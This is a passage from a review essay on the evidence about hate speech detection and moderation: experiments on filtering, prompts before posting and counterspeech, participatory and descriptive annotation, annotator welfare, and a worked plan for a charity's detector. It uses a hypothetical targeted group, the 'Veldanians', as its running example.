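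Filtering can also harm readers. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar six-week experiment with 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. Symptoms of anxiety and depression increased by 0.15 standard deviations among people who had toxic posts hidden from them, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding the same amount of content at random had no such effect. The filtered group felt lonelier, and the harm was greater for those who saw more posts from peers, so the filter may have cut people off from conversations they valued.

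This surprising result comes from a fairly small group of volunteers and needs to be replicated. The filter also had a low threshold and removed much more than hate speech. Of the toxic political posts it hid whose side the researchers could identify, most came from the participant's own side. A Veldanian who stopped seeing posts about keeping Veldanians out of cafés might feel better even if the average participant felt worse. The researchers suggest labelling toxic posts so that people can choose whether to read them, and don't conclude that moderation is useless.

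Platforms can reduce exposure to toxic posts by changing their recommendations, without hiding particular posts. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) studied 8 million users of an Indian video platform, 2 million of whom got randomly chosen posts instead of personalised recommendations. Those 2 million saw 27% fewer toxic posts, defined here as political posts that attacked Muslims, and shared 20% fewer. But they were 18% more likely to share each toxic post they did see, and spent 35% less time on the platform. A survey found no difference in political attitudes. The experiment changed the whole feed, so it can't show what would happen if a platform removed only the toxic posts.

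### Asking people to reconsider

Twitter tried to influence users before they posted. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week randomised experiment in early 2021 with 219,052 people who had tried to send an offensive reply in English. Half of them saw a message asking whether they wanted to review the reply first, with buttons to send, edit or delete it.

People sent 69% of these replies unchanged, edited 22% and cancelled 9%. In a sample of 100 edits, only 37 made the reply less offensive, while 18 just disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks, and three made the reply worse. The group that saw the prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, without sending significantly fewer replies in total. They were also less likely to write further offensive replies, and got slightly fewer offensive answers from others.

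The prompts to reconsider had a small effect, and people became more likely to ignore them after seeing several. Twitter's classifier both triggered the prompts and counted offensive replies afterwards, so some of the reduction could be due to people disguising words so that it no longer recognised them. All three researchers worked at Twitter at the time. The results are about offensive language in general, and someone who calmly wants to exclude Veldanians may see nothing to reconsider.

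Longer conversations don't necessarily work better. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers had chatbots talk to users who had posted toxic comments, but found no significant effect on how toxic the users' later comments were. The analysis had only 390 observations, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as Twitter's.

In an experiment in Nigeria, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026, *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*) used a detector to find people on X who had posted, shared or liked at least two hateful posts about Nigerian ethnic groups. They randomly assigned 73,136 of them to a control group or to a group that could receive short celebrity videos as advertisements over 20 weeks. Hate posts fell by 2.5% in the second group. Only 45.8% of that group received an advertisement, so the estimated effect on those who did was about 5.5%. Around three-quarters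 of the reduction lasted for the next four months.

But the same people's total posting fell by 4.6%, so the videos may have made them less active rather than less hateful. Any harmless posts that the detector mistook for hate would have become rarer too, which makes the 2.5% reduction harder to interpret. The reduction was not significant among the users who had posted the largest share of hate before the campaign.

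The videos may have had a larger effect on how far hate spread. The researchers examined 400 accounts outside the experiment whose posts participants had often shared. When a larger share of an account's audience had been assigned to the videos, people shared its hate posts less. The researchers estimate an average reduction of about 53%, but they extrapolated this from the effect of a one-point change in the share of the audience assigned to the videos, so it is less certain than the direct result.

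### Fines and attacks on refugees

The best evidence of less harm offline comes from a study of Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful content promptly after users reported it. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) studied what happened after the law took effect in late 2017.

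The researchers first used Perspective to score German tweets about refugees. After the law, tweets by the users who had previously been most toxic became 19% less toxic compared with other users' tweets. For followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), the drop was about 5%. The 5% figure may be more reliable, because people chosen for unusually toxic tweets are likely to seem milder later even without a new law. The data included only tweets that were still online, so the drop reflects both the removal of hateful tweets and any change in what people wrote.

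The researchers then compared attacks on refugees across 4,466 municipalities from 2016 to 2019. Before the law, attacks followed similar trends in places with many and few AfD followers on Facebook. Afterwards, attacks fell by 1% more for each additional standard deviation in the number of followers per person. The comparison can't measure any effect that was the same everywhere, so it doesn't show how much the law reduced attacks overall.

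Their national estimate compares Germany with an artificial counterpart built from other countries' data. It suggests there were about 250 fewer hate crimes a year, including crimes against groups other than refugees. The effect was twice as large for anti-refugee attacks by several people as for those by one person, while surveys showed no improvement in attitudes towards refugees. The law may therefore have made it harder to organise attacks online without making people less hostile.

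The number of arriving refugees had already fallen, and other changes could have affected places with many AfD supporters differently from other places. The researchers checked several such explanations and got similar results, but the study was not a randomised experiment. The law worked through user reports and the threat of fines. Platforms may have used detectors to comply, but the study did not measure how much the detectors contributed.

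### Who built the detectors

In most of these studies, software chose the posts or people to act on, measured the results, or did both.

| Study | What changed for users | What the detector did | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Datafication of Hate* | Monitoring by a public authority | Ranked posts for lawyers | The project team |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Hiding, or deletion with a warning | Chose comments | Meta |
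| Grüning and Katsaros | Filtered comments or feeds | Chose posts and comments | Nextdoor; later Jigsaw (Perspective) |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, 2025 | Filtered feeds | Chose what to hide | Unitary (Detoxify, open source) |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, 2026 | Filtered feeds | Chose what to hide | Jigsaw (Perspective) |
| Kalra | Random recommendations | Measured toxicity | Jigsaw (Perspective) |
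| Katsaros and colleagues | A prompt before posting | Triggered prompts and measured results | Twitter, using BERT |
| Jahani and colleagues | Celebrity videos | Chose participants and measured results | Researchers (NaijaXLM-T) |
| Jiménez Durán and colleagues | Fines for platforms | Measured toxicity | Jigsaw (Perspective) |

Only the Finnish and Nigerian studies used detectors that came mainly from academic research, and neither used them to remove posts. The Nigerian study is probably the better example of a social use for this research. It used NaijaXLM-T, a model trained on Nigerian social media posts, to choose an audience from 2.8 million accounts. A mistake meant that someone saw an unnecessary video rather than losing a post. Tonneau, the lead author of *HATEDAY*, calculated the hate scores.

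Like Twitter's test, the Nigerian study used one detector both to choose participants and to measure the results, so it could also have missed disguised hate. Researchers could check this by having people read a random sample of later posts from both groups without knowing which group each post came from.

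## Do the recommended practices close the gap?

Critics of hate speech detection recommend that researchers make decisions with affected communities, plan how to handle annotators' disagreements, document their data and look after the people who have to read it. There is decent evidence that some of these practices change the data, often for the better. There is much less evidence that they lead more people to use a detector or reduce the harm hate speech does.

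### Consulting a community and sharing control

Participation can range from attending a single meeting to running the whole project. In 2023, Delgado and colleagues proposed a four-level scale to describe it. For a detector of anti-Veldanian posts, the levels might look like this.

| Level | What Veldanians do | Who decides whether to release the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Comment on the researchers' plan | The researchers |
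| Include | Help to write the definition and label posts | The researchers |
| Collaborate | Set the goals together with the researchers | Both |
| Own | Start and run the project, and hire researchers if they need them | Veldanians |

Dinkar and colleagues applied this scale to the 74 counterspeech studies they reviewed. They rated six as "consult" and four as between "consult" and "include", and listed none higher. In 26 studies, the researchers or other academics labelled or judged the replies. Some papers call these academics "experts", while others use the word for charity workers. Researchers can therefore describe a dataset as expert-annotated even though no charity took part, which is one way participation becomes token.

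For the original CONAN dataset, staff of non-governmental organisations wrote both the hateful examples and the replies, and other people paraphrased the replies. For some later versions, software drafted new material and the organisations' staff checked and corrected it. Nearly half of the 74 studies reuse an existing dataset, and 66% of those use one from the CONAN family, so about a third of the studies use data from a few early collaborations.

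Reusing datasets saves charities time, but it gives them no say in the new project and no chance to point out which examples are out of date. Dinkar and colleagues also suspect that some language models were trained on these datasets. If so, a model could do well by repeating a memorised reply.

Many teams lack the money or contacts to do better. One team in the review used crowdworkers because it had no direct access to charity staff. These limits are a good reason not to demand full collaboration from every doctoral student, but funders could ease them by paying charities for their time, as Dinkar and colleagues did.

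### What five charities asked before replying

Dinkar and colleagues also held focus groups with five British organisations that work on violence against women, including online abuse. They showed participants real hateful posts, mostly from X, and asked how best to respond. The participants wanted to know a good deal before answering:

- When did the author write the post? A reply to an old post may bring it new attention.
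- How many people have seen or shared it?
- How many followers does the author have, and does he or she often post such things?
- Does the author seem to know the target personally?
- Is it one person's harassment, or are many people attacking the same target at once?

How to reply to hate speech would depend on its author and on whom the reply is meant to reach. Participants from two organisations favoured sarcasm or shaming for an author with a large following, but a kinder tone for a young person who might be drifting towards extremism. One suggested that a single reply could shut down the author, offer the target support and educate bystanders. Some organisations had strict policies against engaging the author.

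Counterspeech datasets contain almost none of this information. About 43% of the studies don't mention which group the hate speech targets, and Dinkar and colleagues know of no dataset that records whom a reply addresses. A model trained on such data would answer "Keep Veldanians out of our cafés" in the same way whether a minister or a 14-year-old had posted it.

The focus groups therefore revealed a fault that no benchmark score would have shown. But Dinkar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether replies based on this advice work better. They also spoke to only five organisations about one kind of abuse, and a charity for Veldanians might want different things.

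### A filter built with activists in India

Uli is a browser tool from India that hides abusive posts from its user but leaves them visible to everyone else. It can also hide particular words and archive posts. The team first talked to more than thirty activists and researchers in South Asia, according to Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (2023) in *The Uli Dataset*. Fatigue was the most prominent effect of hate speech in these discussions, according to Arora and Prabhakar (2024) in *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection*.

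Participants did not worry that the tool, Uli, would hide too much. If it wrongly hides a post, one person misses it and the author loses only that reader. Participants also wanted Uli to catch abuse that platforms' rules allow. A researcher who copied a platform's definition and tried to minimise false alarms would have built a tool that didn't meet their needs.

Activists also changed the question that annotators had to answer. The original question was whether a post was gendered abuse. Pairs of annotators labelled the same hundred posts, discussed their disagreements and repeated this two or three times. They turned out to be imagining different recipients. The team therefore asked one question about posts aimed at women or other people of marginalised genders, and another about posts that were not.

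Other advice was harder to follow. Participants stressed that what counts as abuse depends on who is speaking, to whom, and what else is happening at the time. The team, however, replaced the usernames mentioned in tweets, so annotators couldn't see whom a tweet addressed. Participants also reported that much abuse came as images and videos, but the dataset contains only text.

The better of two detectors trained on the data reached macro-averaged F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.90, depending on the language and question. Those scores probably won't hold for an ordinary feed, because the team collected tweets that contained slurs, came from known abusers or replied to prominent women. Arora and colleagues measured agreement and accuracy, but not whether Uli's users felt less tired.

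The work was also slow, taking a year from the first interviews to the last labels. For three months of that year, the core team repeatedly labelled posts to settle the guidelines. The team included speakers of all three languages (Hindi, Tamil and Indian English) but doubted it could have done the same for ten languages.

### Teachers test language models in Argentina

EDIA, a tool from Argentina, lets people without programming skills look for stereotypes in language models. A user types sentences that differ only in the group or trait they mention, such as "A teacher from Buenos Aires is rich" and "A teacher from Buenos Aires is poor". EDIA then ranks the sentences by the probability the model assigns to each. EDIA doesn't detect hate speech, but models like those it examines are now used to do so, and a model that assigns a high probability to an insulting generalisation may also fail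 to flag it.

In *HESEIA*, Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues (2025) used EDIA in a training course for 370 secondary school teachers. The teachers helped write the consent form and planned lessons for their own subjects, and 5,370 students took part. The teachers and students produced 45,416 sentences together.

Four language models missed these stereotypes more often than those in older datasets. GPT-4o mini missed 37% of them, compared with 22% of those in a Spanish version of an established benchmark. The teachers may have found local prejudices that the models hadn't learned. But some sentences, such as "Wind power is accessible to the rich", are hardly stereotypes, and nobody outside the participating communities checked them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

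The course cost sponsors $300 per teacher, or about $111,000 for all 370. That would be expensive for a dataset alone, but teachers received 36 hours of accredited training and spent at most two hours writing sentences. About 66% completed the course, compared with an average of 41% for such courses in the region. The training is a good answer to the complaint that researchers take communities' knowledge and give nothing back. A charity might likewise prefer training or staff time to being thanked in a paper.

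### One written rule or many opinions

Low agreement among annotators can mean that they misunderstood the task or that they really hold different views. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should decide beforehand whether annotators will all apply one written rule (prescriptive annotation) or give their own opinions (descriptive annotation). Disagreement is a sign that something went wrong in the first case, but part of the result in the second.

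To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had each group label the same 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance agreement.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
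| Apply the definition with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators given a short definition agreed no more than those given none, and they seem to have fallen back on their own opinions. According to Röttger and colleagues, the labels in most NLP datasets likewise neither followed a consistent rule nor properly captured the range of views.

A platform that wants to enforce its policy needs prescriptive labels. Writing the guidelines takes expertise, and annotators need training and enough time for each post. The resulting rule may still be unfair to Veldanians, but they can at least see it and object to it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which guideline justified each label. If a platform later dropped its ban on calls for social exclusion, researchers could then find the labels that depended on that ban without annotating the data again.

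A charity that wants to know how Veldanians experience a post needs descriptive labels, which are hard to collect for a different reason. Representing a population's views fairly takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per post. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite had 641 annotators but covered only 15 posts.

### When a community disagrees with itself

Researchers increasingly keep annotators' separate labels and train models to predict the disagreement, as Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, found in a survey of more than 110 works. One method, jury learning, predicts how a chosen group of people would vote on a post. Suppose that 80% of Veldanians but only 30% of other people would call a certain post hateful. If 5% of the jury is Veldanian, as in the general population, the expected share of "hateful" votes is:

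0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.325

The majority finds the post acceptable. If half the jury is Veldanian, the result changes:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

Keeping annotators' disagreements in the data makes minority views visible, but someone still has to choose the jury, the group whose judgments decide the label. A different jury can make the same post count as hateful even though no annotator has changed their mind. Xu and Jurgens find that research on fairness in this area mostly describes how groups differ and seldom settles which differences are acceptable.

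The calculation also treats Veldanians as a bloc, although 20% of them disagree with the rest. Xu and Jurgens warn that a person's group doesn't reliably predict how they will label a text. In one study they cite, people's moral values influenced what they found offensive more than their geographic or cultural background did. In another, annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time, so some apparent differences of perspective are mistakes.

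Uli's annotators shared a commitment to gender rights, but their agreement on one of the English questions was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.26). Asking two or three Veldanians and calling the result "the community's view" would therefore be misleading, although the disagreement doesn't make the annotators' participation pointless.

Discussion can at least separate misunderstandings from real differences. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes a project that used consultation to find out why its annotators disagreed, and reports that the annotators came to understand each other's views better. If a disagreement remains, researchers can publish the separate labels, as Uli's team did.

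Recruiting annotators with relevant experience probably improves accuracy somewhat. Arora and colleagues cite Waseem's 2016 study, in which detectors trained on feminist activists' labels outperformed those trained on amateurs' labels. But the activists' labels did not prevent bias against African American English. Annotators who understand sexism may know little about another group's dialect, and they can't correct bias in the search used to collect the tweets.

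### The cost of reading abuse

The people who best understand an attack on their community may also find it most painful to read. Labelling the English posts for Uli took about 10,400 readings, or roughly 2,000 per person. Annotators could skip any question or post and leave the project at any time. All but one, who asked to remain anonymous, became co-authors of the paper. Four of the original twenty left early, though not necessarily because of the content.

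The team paid annotators for each post they labelled. This rewards their work, but someone who needs a break after a violent post loses money. Paying by the hour, including breaks, would avoid this but make the budget harder to predict.

Protecting annotators can conflict with preserving their disagreements. Uli's team planned to have three people label only a fifth of the posts, so for most posts nobody can tell whether another activist would have agreed. Getting three labels for every post would have shown more about where annotators disagree, but it would also have required them to read much more abuse. A sensible compromise is to collect extra labels only for posts where they could change a decision.

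Ivetta and colleagues protected students by keeping overtly offensive material out of the classroom. That was clearly right for a school, but it means their dataset can't show how models handle threats or violent abuse. Hate speech researchers can't avoid such material altogether. They can warn annotators beforehand, limit session length and offer support, and they should ask afterwards whether these measures helped.

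### Documentation and what it can change

A data statement describes why researchers chose certain texts, what variety of language the texts contain, and who wrote and labelled them. A charity can use it to see that a detector was trained on American tweets and may not suit Veldanians. Writing a statement takes little work if the team keeps records from the start, but it may be impossible later if nobody asked the annotators about their backgrounds.

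Conferences use checklists to encourage disclosure. Dinkar and colleagues, citing one used for NLP's main conferences, note that researchers now normally report annotators' age, education and gender. But counterspeech papers still leave out basic facts about the hate speech, such as its target, possibly because researchers report what a checklist covers and give less thought to the rest.

A checklist that researchers complete when they submit a paper can change how they treat that paper's annotators only if they know about it from the start. Wang and colleagues noticed greater attention to ethics in newer papers, which could be due to checklists, changing attitudes or both. This is evidence of what researchers write rather than what they do. A conference could test the effect of checklists by giving some teams help with the checklist at the start of their projects, then comparing their annotators'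 pay and working conditions with those of other teams' annotators.

Even careful documentation can contain mistakes. The Uli paper first describes its second question as the broader one, covering any abuse aimed at a person of a marginalised gender, but its final list of questions gives essentially that description for the first question. The annotators' answers fit the earlier version, because nearly all of them said yes to only the second question far more often than to only the first. Someone who relied on the final list could train a detector on the wrong label. If one person outside the team tried to use the dataset before its release, they would probably catch such errors.

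### Replying instead of removing

Counterspeech avoids some of the objections to detection because it leaves the original post online and silences nobody. Rizwan and colleagues found that 9 of 14 platforms and 3 of 14 countries encourage either counterspeech or rewording a message to make it less toxic. However, they report that platforms have not widely adopted either method. Large-scale counterspeech also still needs a detector or many volunteers to find the hateful posts.

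Some evidence suggests that automatic replies can limit attention to hate. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) posted 753 replies written by a language model under tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees in Poland. Among tweets with at least ten views, those that got a reply received over 20% less engagement than similar tweets that didn't. That could slow the spread of hate, but it doesn't show that the tweets' authors became less hostile or that refugees felt safer.

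Generated replies could also do harm. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel had a language model write replies tailored to each toxic post, and warned in the title of their 2024 paper that generative AI "may backfire for counterspeech". Charities in Dinkar and colleagues' focus groups said that a reply can draw attention to a post that people had forgotten. One organisation feared that a bot would reinforce stereotypes about feminists, and young activists in another wanted every generated reply to be identified as artificial.

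Results also depend on what counts as success. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) points out that a reply might aim to change the author's mind, calm an argument, support the target, encourage bystanders to speak up or improve the general tone. People often rate empathetic and constructive replies highly, while findings on humour, questions and denunciation are mixed. But a high rating doesn't mean a reply achieves any of these aims. The same caution applies to *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), which examines how information about the author, conversation and community affects the perceived quality of replies. It notes that researchers still know little about which kinds of counterspeech work best in which conditions.

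Software could instead help people write their own replies. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing* (2024) describes earlier research which found that people hesitate to use replies written entirely by AI because they lose their own voice and worry about authenticity. A draft that a Veldanian can edit or reject seems safer than a bot that replies to thousands of people. Researchers would still need to test what happens after someone posts the reply.

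### A plan for one charity's detector

Combining these practices in one project shows how much work they require and where they could make a difference. Suppose about 20,000 public posts a day mention Veldania, and two support workers at a charity can read 400 of them. They want to offer help to people who are being attacked, so they need a detector to select which posts they read first. The detector would not remove posts or report anyone to the police.

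Researchers who can't identify who would use their work and for what decision should reconsider the project before collecting data. For example, Wong reports that the New Zealand government shelved its planned hate speech reforms in February 2023. A more accurate measure of hate speech would then have had no immediate use in that legislation, although it might have helped campaigners who wanted to revive it.

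The charity next compares the costs of mistakes. Let p be the probability that a post is hateful, a the cost of flagging a harmless post and b the cost of missing a hateful one. Flagging a post has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and passing over it has an expected cost of p × b. Flagging is therefore better when:

p > a / (a + b)

If the support workers consider one missed attack as bad as reading 19 harmless posts, then a is 1, b is 19, and any post with more than a 5% chance of being hateful is worth flagging. A platform that deletes posts might consider a wrongful deletion four times as bad as a miss, which gives a threshold of 80%. This is why Uli's users could accept errors that would be unacceptable in automatic removal. However, the formula needs actual probabilities, and a detector's raw scores may not be probabilities.

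The test must use the charity's own feed. Suppose the detector flags 400 of the 20,000 posts in one day. Veldanian annotators then read a random sample of 300 flagged posts and 2,000 unflagged ones, following guidelines they helped to write.

| | Flagged posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that day | 400 | 19,600 |
| Posts in the sample | 300 | 2,000 |
| Hateful posts in the sample | 90 | 8 |
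| Estimated hateful posts that day | 120 | 78 |

Precision is 30%, and estimated recall is 120 / (120 + 78), or 61%. Because the second sample contained only eight hateful posts, recall could plausibly be between about 44% and 78%. At 100 posts an hour, each annotator needs 23 hours to read the 2,300 posts, though fewer than 100 of them are hateful. The charity should spread the reading over several days and check separately how the detector classifies Veldanians' own posts, including those with "veldo".

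People need a way to correct mistakes even if the detector deletes nothing. If a support worker publicly answers a harmless post, the post's author should be able to reach someone who can withdraw the reply and correct the label. Veldanians should also be able to report attacks that the detector missed.

The charity could run a 24-week trial to find out whether the detector helps. In 12 randomly chosen weeks, the support workers would read the posts that the detector ranked highest. In the other 12, they would read the same number of posts found with a keyword search. The main outcome would be how soon people under attack received support, and the charity would also ask them whether the support had helped. If the keyword search did as well, the charity would have no reason to maintain the detector.

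Before the trial, the charity and a panel of Veldanians would agree on when to stop. They might end the project if fewer than one in five flagged posts were hateful for two months in a row, if the detector flagged Veldanians' harmless posts much more often than other people's, or if after 24 weeks support still arrived no sooner. They should also stop if the staff could no longer cope with the material, or if the list of authors could not be kept from people who might misuse it. The panel needs the power to end the project without the researchers' consent, because the researchers may still want to publish a paper.
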